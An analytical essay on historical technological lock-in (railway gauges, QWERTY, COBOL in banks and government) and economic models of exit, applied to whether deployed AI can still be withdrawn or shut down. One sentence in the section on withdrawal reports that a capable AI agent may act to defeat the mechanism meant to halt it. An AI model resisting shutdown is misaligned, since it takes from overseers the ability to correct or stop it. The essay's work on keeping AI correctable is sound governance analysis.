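# Historical technological lock-in as a guide to when AI can no longer be withdrawn

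## What it means for a technology to become too costly to withdraw

Technological lock-in occurs when users stay with a technology because leaving it would cost more than staying, even if something better exists. Economists have written about it since the 1980s, usually using examples such as keyboards and computer operating systems, where the harm is mostly inefficiency. Lock-in is a harder problem when a technology does serious damage and the people with the power to remove it would still leave it running, because too much relies on it and nothing could replace it in time. Past cases can help show how heavily people must rely on a technology, and how slow its replacement must be, for this to happen.

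People now ask whether artificial intelligence can still be withdrawn because developers cannot find every fault in a system before they release it. If a deployed system proves harmful, correcting the mistake may depend on being able to withdraw the system. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) builds an incident-response framework on the premise that some catastrophic risks may appear only after deployment, and discusses emergency shutdown as one possible response. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets an engineering requirement that a deployment must not create technical or operational dependencies that would prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point.

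That requirement becomes hard to meet once a hospital or a bank has arranged its work around the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet still struggle to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since tested fallbacks and retained human expertise make the system easier to interrupt. For them, the important question is "whether delegation remains reversible in practice".

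In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and he looked for the features that raise it: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

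The record since then is better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies often did gain control, though late. Polluting cars were already widespread when regulators made manufacturers clean up the exhaust, but the technology could be repaired while it stayed in use, so nobody had to do without cars. The ability to withdraw a technology therefore matters most where no such repair exists, or where the harm spreads faster than the repair.

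### The terms, with everyday examples

Path dependence means that earlier choices narrow or steer later ones, even after the original reasons have gone. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway to a track width he knew from coal tramways. Other lines copied it, and more than half the world's railways use that width today, although engineers credit wider track with better performance. A path-dependent outcome is not necessarily inferior, and economists still argue over whether the QWERTY keyboard is worse than its rival, the Dvorak layout. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) makes the more modest point that early typists had no good reason to wait for a better keyboard, so the market never really tested whether waiting was worthwhile.

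A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move from one technology to another. Klemperer traces it to any investment a buyer has made with one seller and would have to repeat with the next. Examples include the effort of moving to a new bank account or learning a new software package. Large switching costs produce lock-in. For example, the owner of a cheap printer keeps buying expensive ink because the ink for another printer will not fit.

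A technology has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example. Network effects create a stronger kind of lock-in. Farrell and Klemperer (2007) observe in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs tie a buyer to a seller, whereas network effects can tie an entire market to an early choice. A household can change banks by paying the switching costs itself, but to leave the telephone network, it would need its friends to leave too.

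All of this vocabulary comes from people choosing between rival products. Withdrawing a technology raises a different problem, which is what happens in the meantime to the function it served. We can define the terms for this problem using the example of a house with a gas boiler.

- **Dependence** is the share of a function that would stop if the technology were gone today, before anyone turns to a substitute. If the boiler supplies nine-tenths of the heat and a wood stove the rest, dependence is 90%.
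- **Fallback** is another way of performing the function that exists now and that people can put to use. Two electric heaters in the cupboard qualify. A plan to buy heaters does not.
- **Replacement time** is the time needed to restore the function by other means, here perhaps the ten days before a fitter has a new boiler working.
- **Tolerable interruption** is the longest the function can be down before the harm becomes unacceptable to those responsible. For a family with a baby that may be one night in January and the whole of July.

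Continuity planners have used something like the last of these for years. NIST's *MTD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute on "maximum tolerable downtime", defines this as the time a process can be disrupted without significant harm to the organisation's mission. TechTarget's *recovery time objective (RTO)* applies a similar limit to a single computer system and ties it to the revenue lost per unit of time. Both are limits on what an organisation can bear, whereas replacement time is how long the job will really take, whatever limit a plan sets.

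Fallbacks need the most scrutiny because they can erode while firms still count on them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts the AI components of British financial firms into three classes: substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could run in reduced or manual form, and irreducible if the service would fail without the component. In one hypothetical example, a bank-style customer assistant is backed by a staffed contact centre. The service is degradable as long as the centre can absorb the calls. Once the assistant works well, the firm has a common incentive to save money by cutting the centre's staff. Each cut moves the service closer to irreducible, while the risk register still lists the centre as the fallback.

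### When withdrawal is a live option

Withdrawing a technology is a realistic option when someone has the authority to order it and the means to carry it out, and would judge the loss suffered until the technology's function is restored to be smaller than the harm avoided. If any of these conditions fails, withdrawal is no longer a realistic option, even if the technology still has an off switch.

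The means of stopping an AI system can fail for technical reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an AI-mediated process may run across several machines, companies and jurisdictions, so stopping one instance leaves the others working. Other people and programs may also have acted on its outputs already. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) adds that a capable AI agent, unlike a train or a chemical plant, may act to defeat the mechanism meant to halt it.

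The option to withdraw a technology is lost economically when the person in charge can still shut the system down, and knows how, but doing so would cost more than leaving it on. That person may be right to leave it on. If there was a failure, it happened years earlier, when nobody paid to keep a fallback.

Political loss occurs when no one has the authority to withdraw a technology, or when whoever has it dares not use it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists legal authority and the ability to build political support among the things needed for control, along with technical and administrative competence. It also describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it as it spreads. Legal authority to withdraw AI is limited. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping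 AI in only seven.

He also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them no stop occurred. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems. Two language models coded the incidents, which is a reason for some caution. The larger limitation here is that the study covers the authority and means to stop a harm, not dependence on the technology. A fraudster's deepfake can go unstopped even though nobody depends on it, so the 80% figure does not measure lock-in.

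### What the gap costs

Suppose a function is worth $10 million a day and 60% of it depends on one technology. Spare capacity elsewhere covers 20 points of that 60. Removing the technology then stops 40% of the function and loses $4 million a day. If a replacement takes 5 days, the gap costs $20 million. If it takes 180 days, the gap costs $720 million. In general:

gap cost = daily value × (dependence − fallback) × replacement time

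If withdrawal would avoid $100 million of harm, an official facing the 5-day gap should order it and one facing the 180-day gap should not, although the technology is equally harmful and people rely on it equally in both cases. The cost of withdrawal equals the harm avoided when the gap is 25 days. This is one point on the rollback threshold, the combination of dependence and replacement time beyond which those with authority would no longer order a withdrawal. Other points follow from the same $10 million function and $100 million of harm.

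| Share of the function that stops, after fallback | Loss per day | Days until the gap costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | 100 |
| 40% | $4 million | 25 |
| 60% (no fallback at all) | $6 million | about 17 |
| 100% | $10 million | 10 |

Whether a technology can be withdrawn depends on how quickly it can be replaced and how much spare capacity exists, as well as on how much people depend on it. A technology that performs an entire function can be removed if people can replace it within a week, while one that performs a tenth of it may not be removable if replacement takes a year. More spare capacity has the same effect as faster replacement. In the 180-day case, raising it from 20 points to 55 would cut the gap cost to $90 million and make withdrawal worthwhile again.

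The calculation makes a large simplification by assuming that nothing recovers until the replacement is complete. This overstates the loss, because in practice people restore the important parts first. If recovery were linear over the 180 days, the loss would halve to $360 million. The calculation also treats every day alike, which understates the loss. The tenth day without payroll is much worse than the first, and once an interruption passes the tolerable limit, a firm may fail or a patient may die. The formula also leaves out the price of the replacement.

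The gap cost is fairly easy to estimate and falls at once on whoever ordered the withdrawal. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete and immediate, while its harms tend to be diffuse and delayed. An official who weighs a certain loss of $20 million this week against a disputed $100 million in harm over ten years may well leave the technology in place, so officials probably decide against withdrawal earlier than the table implies.

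### One product, one supplier, a whole class

A recall of one car model, the collapse of one carmaker and a ban on cars are all withdrawals, but they affect drivers very differently. Similarly, a firm can lose one AI model, one supplier and all its models, or the use of language models altogether.

A firm that loses a product can usually substitute a competitor's, which takes as long as adapting and testing the new product. Losing a supplier is worse than losing its products one at a time. Shelby gives the case of a single AI provider that supports a firm's customer assistant, its internal productivity tools and the document analysis it uses to take on new customers. Even if none of these uses is critical on its own, they would all stop at once. Other firms that rely on the same provider would be looking for alternatives in the same week, and they might find that they had all been counting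 on the same spare capacity.

When a whole class of technology is withdrawn, users can't switch to a rival product. They have to return to whatever they did before, if somebody still knows how, and replacement time may include hiring and training. Evidence about withdrawal at one level, such as a single product, is therefore a poor guide to withdrawal at another. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US government directive, but AI models as a class remained available.

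### What each kind of evidence can show

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents an economic model in which human skill declines while people delegate to AI and recovers slowly after the AI is gone. In the model, undoing a decade of delegation takes centuries of practice without AI. Keeping a fifth of tasks free of AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline when AI capability is 0.9 on the model's scale. Both results follow from the model's assumptions and nobody has observed either, and the recovery time in particular should not be read as a forecast. The model's useful prediction, which researchers could test, is that people regain a skill more slowly than they lose it. If so, people kept as a fallback for AI become less able to replace it each year they go without practice, and a gap cost calculated at deployment will later be too low.

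Case histories show what reasons people had at the time. Records survive of who could have acted, and what they feared would happen, when banks kept their COBOL programs, when internet addressing moved slowly from IPv4 to IPv6, and when governments rescued banks judged too big to fail. But historians are drawn to these technologies because they proved hard to remove, so we can't tell from such cases how many equally important technologies were withdrawn with little difficulty.

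Forced withdrawals are the best source on gap costs because the losses occur and people can measure them. They also test fallbacks. Some that looked adequate on paper fail, and people improvise others that no plan had listed. But authorities are more willing to order a withdrawal when they expect the losses to be tolerable, so recorded losses are probably lower than they would have been in the cases where no one ordered one. A sudden ban or an accidental outage is better evidence of gap costs than a phase-out with years of notice.

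Comparisons across many cases can test whether dependence and replacement time distinguish the technologies that people withdrew from those they kept. They need to measure both consistently and allow for other differences, such as the size of the harm and the strength of the industry defending the product. They also need to record whether each technology left use and how long its function was disrupted. *Social Control of Technological Risks* instead compares many technologies by how well societies managed the risks, and by that measure the cleaner car is a success even though people kept using cars.

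## Economic models of when leaving stops being worthwhile

The rollback threshold describes an official's decision about whether to order a withdrawal. Most technologies never face such an order, and whether they remain in use depends on the separate choices of thousands of users. By the time an official considers removal, those choices have already determined how much depends on the technology. Economists have modelled these choices since the 1980s. Each of the main models has a point past which people stop leaving, and we can calculate that point using made-up but reasonable numbers.

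### How an early lead ends the competition

W. Brian Arthur wrote the best-known model in 1983 and published it in 1989, according to the biographical page *W. Brian Arthur*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, each when their old equipment wears out. They must choose A or B immediately and keep it. Half are R-users, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-users, who naturally prefer B.

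In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a user's payoff has a fixed part, for taste, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already chosen the same technology. The payoffs are as follows, where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen A and B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-user | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

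The numbers r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. When they are positive, economists call this increasing returns. Increasing returns can come from experience, as engineers improve a machine while more people use it, or from network effects, which the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* illustrates with railway gauges.

An S-user will go against their own taste and choose A when a_S + s × n_A is larger than b_S + s × n_B. Rearranging gives the lock-in point:

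n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose an S-user gets 4 from A and 10 from B before counting other adopters, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. B starts with an advantage of 6, which shrinks by 0.1 for every adopter by which A leads and disappears when A leads by 60. Once A's lead passes 60, S-users choose A as well, so every new adopter extends the lead. If R-users have the mirror-image payoffs (10 from A, 4 from B), B wins once it leads by more than 60.

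Until one side gets that far, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the running difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If A gets 30 ahead, its chance rises to about 75%, even though its only gain over B is in the number of people using it.

A subsidy can reopen the competition, but the larger the lead, the larger the subsidy must be. Suppose A has 200 adopters and B has 40. An S-user now gets 24 from A and 14 from B, so a subsidy of more than 10 per adopter is needed to bring S-users back to B. R-users still choose A at that level, and the lead drifts around 160. To win over R-users too, the subsidy must exceed 22. Every newcomer then chooses B, and after 221 of them B is locked in. The total cost is about 4,900, in the same units as the payoffs. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small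 Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the published model, Arthur concludes that small subsidies to the losing technology achieve nothing, while large ones drive out the winner. A government that wants to keep both technologies in use has only a narrow range of subsidies to choose from.

Arthur's model defines the lock-in point as a lead in adopters, which doesn't correspond to any fixed level of dependence. A lead of 60 adopters gives A 80% of the market when the split is 80 to 20, but 53% when it is 530 to 470. The model also leaves out the gap cost, because nobody who has chosen A ever gives it up and the function never stops. Arthur's result is about new users. It explains how a technology comes to perform most of a function, which is the situation an official later faces.

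Not every technology locks out its rivals. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared their market into the 1920s because each suited different grades of cotton. Two technologies with increasing returns can also share a market if the gains from experience level off, as they often do.

### Users who wait for each other

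In Arthur's model, users don't have to guess what others will do, because only past choices affect them. In articles published in 1985 and 1986, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled users who do have to guess. For example, two firms might exchange files all day with an old program. Each gains 10 a year while both use it, and each would gain 12 a year if both moved to a new program. If only one moved, it would gain just 6, because it could no longer exchange files easily, and the other would gain 7.

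If the firms know each other's payoffs, the first to move can be sure the other will follow, since following gives it a payoff of 12 and staying gives it 7. Farrell and Saloner showed that firms with the same preferences and full information don't get stuck on an inferior standard.

The firms do get stuck when each is unsure how much the other wants the new program. A firm that moves first and believes the other will follow with probability p can expect 12p + 6(1 − p), which is more than the 10 it has now only if p is above two-thirds. If each firm puts the chance at 60%, neither moves, and both forgo 2 a year for as long as the doubt lasts. The option to follow later makes waiting even more attractive. Farrell and Saloner called the result excess inertia. Firms that both want to move can avoid it by talking. When they disagree, talking can make it worse, because the firm that prefers the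 old program can discourage the other by announcing that it will stay.

The 1986 article adds an installed base, meaning the people who already use the old technology, and lets new users arrive over time. The first people to choose the new technology lose the most from being incompatible with everyone else, so they may hold back even if the change would be worth it overall. Newcomers may also make the opposite mistake and rush to the new technology without counting the loss to the people they strand on the old one. Farrell and Saloner called this excess momentum. Suppliers can exploit both tendencies. A temporary price cut at the right moment can keep a rival out permanently, and announcing a product early can persuade buyers to wait for it.

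An authority can break this kind of lock-in much more easily than users can. If a regulator orders both firms to change on the same day, neither has to doubt that the other will change, and each gains 2 a year. So if users can't leave a technology by themselves, that is only weak evidence that nobody could withdraw it. The order does have to cover everyone, because if it covers only one firm, that firm again can't be sure what the other will do.

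### Leaving when the future is uncertain

Even a user who doesn't need to wait for others to leave may stay with something that has become unprofitable. Dixit (1992) notes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms often absorb operating losses for long periods before they close. In a 1989 model, he had offered the explanation that leaving gives up the chance that things will improve.

In the simplest version, a user gets a benefit P each year from a technology, beyond what the next-best alternative would give, and pays a running cost C. The benefit changes unpredictably, with an average growth rate α and a volatility σ. The user can leave at any time by paying an exit cost E, but can't come back. The user discounts future money at a rate ρ.

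Staying forever would be worth P/(ρ − α) − C/ρ. The user doesn't have to stay forever, however, and the right to leave later is worth something extra. That extra value grows as the benefit falls, in proportion to P raised to a negative power β. Two conditions then fix the trigger P*, the benefit at which the user should go. At P*, staying and leaving must be worth the same. The two values must also meet without a kink, because a kink would mean that the user could do better by leaving slightly earlier or later. Solving these gives:

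P* = [β / (β − 1)] × (ρ − α) × (C/ρ − E)

where β is the negative solution of ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0.

If the benefit has no average growth and a volatility of 20%, the discount rate is 5% and the running cost is 1 a year, then β is about −1.16 and the fraction in square brackets is about 0.54. C/ρ is 20, the present value of paying 1 a year forever. If leaving is free, the trigger is 0.54 × 0.05 × 20, or about 0.54. A user who compared only this year's benefit with this year's cost would leave as soon as the benefit fell below 1. The user in Dixit's model stays until the benefit falls to 0.54, losing up to 0.46 a year, because the benefit may recover and a user who leaves cannot return.

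| Exit cost | No volatility | 10% volatility | 20% volatility | 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 20 or more | never | never | never | never |

Each entry is the yearly benefit at which the user leaves. With an exit cost of 5 and 20% volatility, the benefit has to fall to about 0.40. With an exit cost of 20, the user never leaves, however useless the technology becomes, because at a 5% discount rate paying 20 once costs as much as paying 1 a year forever. At a 10% rate, an exit cost of 10 would be enough to keep the user from ever leaving.

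The gap cost belongs in E, along with the price of the replacement. If C also includes the harm that the technology does to other people, the formula describes the decision an official faces. An official who discounts at 5% would then never order a withdrawal whose one-off cost was twenty times the yearly cost of keeping the technology, harm included. This holds only if the harm stays the same from year to year. If the harm is growing, or could arrive all at once, the formula omits the extra harm that waiting could cause, and the official should act earlier than the table suggests.

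Much of the reluctance to leave in Dixit's model comes from exit being final. If the user could leave and return at no cost, the trigger would go back up to 1 and volatility would make no difference. For the same reason, an official should find it easier to suspend a technology than to abolish it, provided that someone keeps the suspended system in working order. Whether uncertainty delays exit depends on what the user might miss by leaving, and in other settings exit can come early. Weeds's *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (1999) models firms running research projects with unpredictable results, and finds that they may abandon a project while it still has positive expected profits.

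### The dispute over QWERTY

Staying can still be the right choice. In Arthur's example, the S-users who choose A once it is far ahead get more from it than they would from B. But when the technologies improve at different rates as people adopt them, users can each choose sensibly and still end up with the worse one. Suppose all users are alike, and A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 4 plus 0.2 for each. The first user takes A, and so does everyone after, because B with no adopters is worth only 4. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, but B would be worth 24 if the same 100 people had chosen it.

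Arthur and the economic historian Paul David believed that this had happened to the typewriter keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that his machine jammed, and rearranged the letters so the typing bars would come up from different directions. Remington made about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it and rival makers copied it. August Dvorak's 1932 layout reportedly let people type 35% faster, but it never caught on. In a 1985 article, David repeated a claim that a typist who retrained on Dvorak would recover the cost within ten days of starting.

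Much of the case for Dvorak rested on a 1944 US Navy study that Dvorak himself seems to have helped supervise. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page hosted by MIT, later investigation showed that the study's experiments were biased at best. In the 1950s the US government's General Services Administration asked Earle Strong to test the layout again. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then gave a matched group extra QWERTY training while the Dvorak group kept practising. Dvorak showed no advantage, and Strong recommended training people on the keyboard they already used.

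Largely on this evidence, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters reply that the two economists left out relevant facts about Strong. Strong's study design is still the better one, because extra training speeds up typists on any keyboard, and only a comparison group can separate that gain from the effect of the layout. His 100 hours are also hard to reconcile with the ten-day claim, because at eight hours a day the typists would have needed more than twelve days just to return to their starting speed. Dvorak may have some small advantage, but QWERTY doesn't prove that markets get stuck with much worse technologies.

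Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis then turned from the keyboard to the general theory in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They complain that people use "path dependence" for three different situations, which they call degrees of path dependence and illustrate with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats.

- In the first degree, early choices have lasting effects but do no harm. If VHS and Beta were equally good and VHS won by luck, nobody lost anything.
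- In the second degree, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. This would be the case if Beta had later turned out to be much better and early buyers had no way to foresee it.
- In the third degree, the mistake was avoidable. Either people had enough information to choose Beta at the time, or everyone would gain from changing now, even after paying for the change, and still nobody does.

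Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because somebody can usually profit by bringing about a better arrangement. If no private party can organise the change, a government may not be able to either. They also include the cost of organising a change in the cost of changing, so staying with VHS is efficient if coordinating millions of video owners would be too expensive. In an encyclopedia entry three years later, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior products had no empirical support in private markets, and that less was known outside markets.

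Putting the sceptics' case, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why, if the Dvorak keyboard is so good, no insurance company with 3,000 typists has found it profitable to switch. David (1999) replies in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that this argument is circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure. What pays for one firm, given what everyone else already uses, may differ from what would have been best for all firms together. He also objects to where the sceptics place the burden of proof. To measure the cost of a wrong choice of technology, an economist would have to simulate how the economy would have developed under the alternative. He says the sceptics demand this of their opponents but have not done it themselves to show that the losses are small.

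David proposes a more modest standard for historians. They should show that several stable paths were once open, and that the one taken was a side effect of what people were doing for other reasons. To claim a market failure as well, they must show that positive feedback kept prices from steering people to the better path. Arthur warns that a winning technology attracts investment and engineering, so it will look superior afterwards whether or not it was the better choice. He cites a 1970 NASA study, which found that a steam-powered car could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. He suggests that petrol engines won because of a small lead gained in the late 1890s, but acknowledges that nobody had yet shown how much of the real economy his theory describes.

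David is right about the circularity in general, but he underrates McCloskey's example. An insurance company with its own typing pool keeps most of the gain from faster typing, and it can switch keyboards even if other firms don't. The sceptics have the stronger argument about typewriters, but David and Arthur are right that a few weak examples don't refute the theory.

The dispute matters less to withdrawal than either side might think, because Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether people would have been better off with another technology, while an official considering withdrawal needs to know how hard it would be to remove the existing one. Even a technology that was the best choice from the start can be impossible to remove if nothing can replace it in time. Technologies past the rollback threshold could therefore be common even if avoidable mistakes are as rare as Liebowitz and Margolis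 believe. By their definitions, a firm that keeps old machinery because running it costs less than buying new is a harmless first-degree case until somebody discovers that the machinery is dangerous.

### Keeping a technology correctable

Arthur's example shows how steeply the cost of changing course can rise in Collingridge's dilemma. Turning the market to B when A was 160 adopters ahead took subsidies of about 4,900. With no adopters on either side, R-users need a subsidy of just over 6 each to choose B, and B would have won after 61 newcomers, at a total cost of about 370. Arthur therefore advises governments with a clear favourite to support it from the start. He concedes that they will often not know which technology deserves support, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma.

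In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that people who decide in ignorance should expect to be wrong and should prefer the options that would be easiest to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. He wanted decisions whose errors people can find quickly and fix cheaply, systems that people can still control once they are running, choices that keep other options open, and choices whose results remain tolerable if the forecasts behind them fail. Two of the measures he used to compare options correspond closely to terms in the rollback threshold. His response time, which is how long a correction takes once people have decided on it, covers replacement time, and his control cost includes the gap cost. He also counted the time needed to notice a mistake, which the economic models leave out because the users in them always know their payoffs.

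Keeping options open costs money, and Arthur's model gives an idea of how much. Suppose a government keeps the market evenly divided, so that 500 of the first thousand adopters use A and 500 use B. The next R-user gets a payoff of 60 from A, and the next S-user gets 60 from B. If all thousand had chosen A, the R-user would get 110 and the S-user 104. The even split keeps the second technology available as a real fallback, but in this example it lowers both users' payoffs by over 40%. Users who see only their own payoff will want to end the split. The numbers are invented, but the same pressure leads firms to cut the staff they count on as a fallback.

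Users lose less from a market divided between two options when the options work together. They lose little if users of A and B can exchange files, or if typists can switch keyboards in an afternoon. For the same reason, a standard that makes rival products compatible keeps it easy to switch between them, but it doesn't help when the whole class of products has to be withdrawn.

### The numbers the models need

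Each threshold depends on particular assumptions. Arthur's requires returns that keep increasing. Farrell and Saloner's firms get stuck because they are unsure about each other, and Dixit's user puts up with losses because returning after leaving is impossible or expensive. Anyone who claims that a real technology has passed the point of no return should be able to say which of these conditions holds.

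Locating the point is harder. In Arthur's example, lock-in comes at a lead of 120 if each earlier adopter adds 0.05 to the payoff, but at a lead of 30 if each adds 0.2. To predict that lead, someone would have to measure how adoption changes a technology's value before the adoption has happened. In the example of the two firms, the outcome depends on whether each firm puts the chance of being followed above or below two-thirds, and firms have good reasons not to reveal their plans. In Dixit's model, estimating volatility at 10% when it is actually 40% raises the calculated free-exit trigger from 0.30 to 0.73.

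The exit cost is the most promising of these quantities because people can measure it by experiment. A firm can move one department to another system, or run for a day without the usual one, and record how long the work takes to recover. Few firms do this before they depend on the technology. Strong's figure of 100 hours of retraining is this kind of measurement, but he made it more than eighty years after Sholes laid out the keyboard.

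## COBOL systems in banks and government

The economic models take the exit cost as an input. Old software is a good source of real figures, because banks and governments have paid to leave it and some have published what they spent. Much of that software is written in COBOL, the Common Business-Oriented Language, which programmers designed in 1959 for jobs such as payroll and accounts. A typical program reads through a file of customers, works out the interest or tax for each, and writes the new balances. Fortune (2023) reports that the US government has processed student-aid applications since 1973 on one COBOL system of about a million lines.

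These old systems often run on new machines. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the government's most troublesome old systems. According to its report, *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, two of the Treasury's tax-processing systems are 59 and 51 years old, but both run on hardware no more than a year old. The Treasury can buy new computers easily enough, but it has not managed to replace the programs.

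### Why the code is hard to replace

Over fifty years, programmers add rules to a program that nobody wrote down anywhere else. Suppose a bank took over a smaller one in 1987 and promised its customers free transfers for life. A programmer, since retired, added three lines to skip the fee on those accounts. If the bank builds a new system from its current price list, the new system will charge those customers for transfers. To avoid this, somebody has to go through the old code and work out which odd rules are mistakes and which were added to keep a promise.

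Programmers disagree about how bad this is. Polizeros' *COBOL still rules seriously* (2017) reports that its writer, who converts 1990s database programs for a living, had never seen a programmer's guide to any of them, and those systems had only 20 to 40 users. A COBOL programmer named Moseley told DW, the German broadcaster, that the language is "self-documenting" and that he can read forty-year-old code and see roughly what the programmer was doing and why. He is probably right about single programs. Readable code helps less when the reason for a rule lies outside the code, as with the promise of 1987.

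Other systems also depend on the old system's output. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), over 60,000 employees work on taxpayers' cases every day through a separate system that uses data from the agency's master files and posts changes back to them, according to the *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. Anyone who replaces the master files must supply the same data in the same form or change the surrounding systems too.

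The people who know the code are leaving. According to Wilkinson's *Remember Cobol?*, the market-research firm Gartner put the number of COBOL programmers in North America at 90,000 in 2000 and expected retirement and death to reduce it by 13% a year, which would halve it every five years. Irrera (2017), in *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT ‘cowboys’ ride into sunset*, profiled Bill Hinshaw, who at 75 was still helping companies avoid computer meltdowns. Some schools and outsourcing firms still teach COBOL, but not to enough people, according to Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down*. Newly trained programmers also have to learn the rules of the particular bank they work for.

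All of this work has to happen while the service keeps running, because payments such as pensions fall due every month. A careful organisation therefore runs the old and new systems side by side for a time to compare their results, and pays for both.

### Where the usage figures come from

Articles about COBOL tend to say that it handles 95% of ATM swipes and 80% of in-person transactions, that 220 billion lines of it are in use, and that it carries $3 trillion of commerce a day. They usually cite Reuters, which published these figures in April 2017. If the figures were right, everyday payments would depend almost entirely on COBOL.

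The figure of 220 billion lines that Reuters printed in 2017 looks like an old forecast that people stopped updating. *5,000,000,000 per Year*, a 2004 blog post, already gives the same figure, which came from Gartner by way of the head of a company that converts old software. According to Wilkinson's article, Gartner's estimate for 2000 was 200 billion lines, growing by 5 billion a year for the next four years, which makes 220 billion in 2004. At that rate, the total would have been 285 billion in 2017.

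A commenter on the technology forum Slashdot attributes the figure of 220 billion lines of COBOL and the ATM percentage to a 1997 survey by DataPro, a company that Gartner bought that year. The commenter says that only 421 companies took part and that DataPro scaled up their answers to cover the whole world. Cobsolete, a website hostile to COBOL, gives the same origin. COBOLworx's *HackaDay on "The Inevitable Return of COBOL"* says instead that the 220 billion figure was produced for Micro Focus, a COBOL vendor. In *220 Billion Lines of COBOL?* (2009), a former magazine editor recalls vendors promoting a figure of 30 billion, which they had been raising for two decades.

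Nobody has settled which account is right, but each traces back to a company that sells COBOL products or to one small survey from the 1990s. Increment likewise attributes the ATM percentage to companies that maintain COBOL systems. Later estimates are no better. In 2023, Fortune quoted a range of 220 billion to 800 billion lines from the software company OpenText, which had bought Micro Focus earlier that year. That range is too wide to show whether COBOL is spreading or dying out.

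These figures are too weak to use as measures of dependence. Better counts exist for smaller groups. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) used emails to officials, news reports and official records to check the unemployment insurance system in each of the fifty US states. Every state had once run its system on COBOL, and 28 still did in 2020.

### What replacement has cost

Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent about five years and more than A$1 billion replacing its core system, the software that holds customers' accounts. The new system worked, but the price gives directors of other banks a good reason to leave such a project to their successors.

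TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, moved them over a single weekend in April 2018 from systems it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived intact but the platform failed, and up to 1.9 million people couldn't get into their accounts. TSB didn't return to normal until December. The failure cost it £330 million, and in December 2022 two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it £48.65 million. TSB bore the cost of a gap in service even though it had prepared a replacement, because the replacement didn't work on the day it took over.

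The IRS has been much more cautious with the Individual Master File, which holds individuals' tax accounts and dates from the 1960s. Most of the code it is now converting is in assembly language, a style of programming even older than COBOL. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), calls the project one of the most complex modernisations in the federal government.

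The project's end date has moved repeatedly. Nextgov/FCW's *A 60-year-old IRS IT system won't finish modernizing until 2030* (2021) reported that the project might run until 2030 and would by then replace only the core functions. GAO's *Information Technology* (2023) found that after well over a decade of work the IRS had suspended two initiatives essential to the replacement. A later plan aimed to retire the file by fiscal year 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program*. The same report puts Congress's funding for all IRS business-systems modernisation, including many other projects, at nearly $6 billion between 1998 and 2024.

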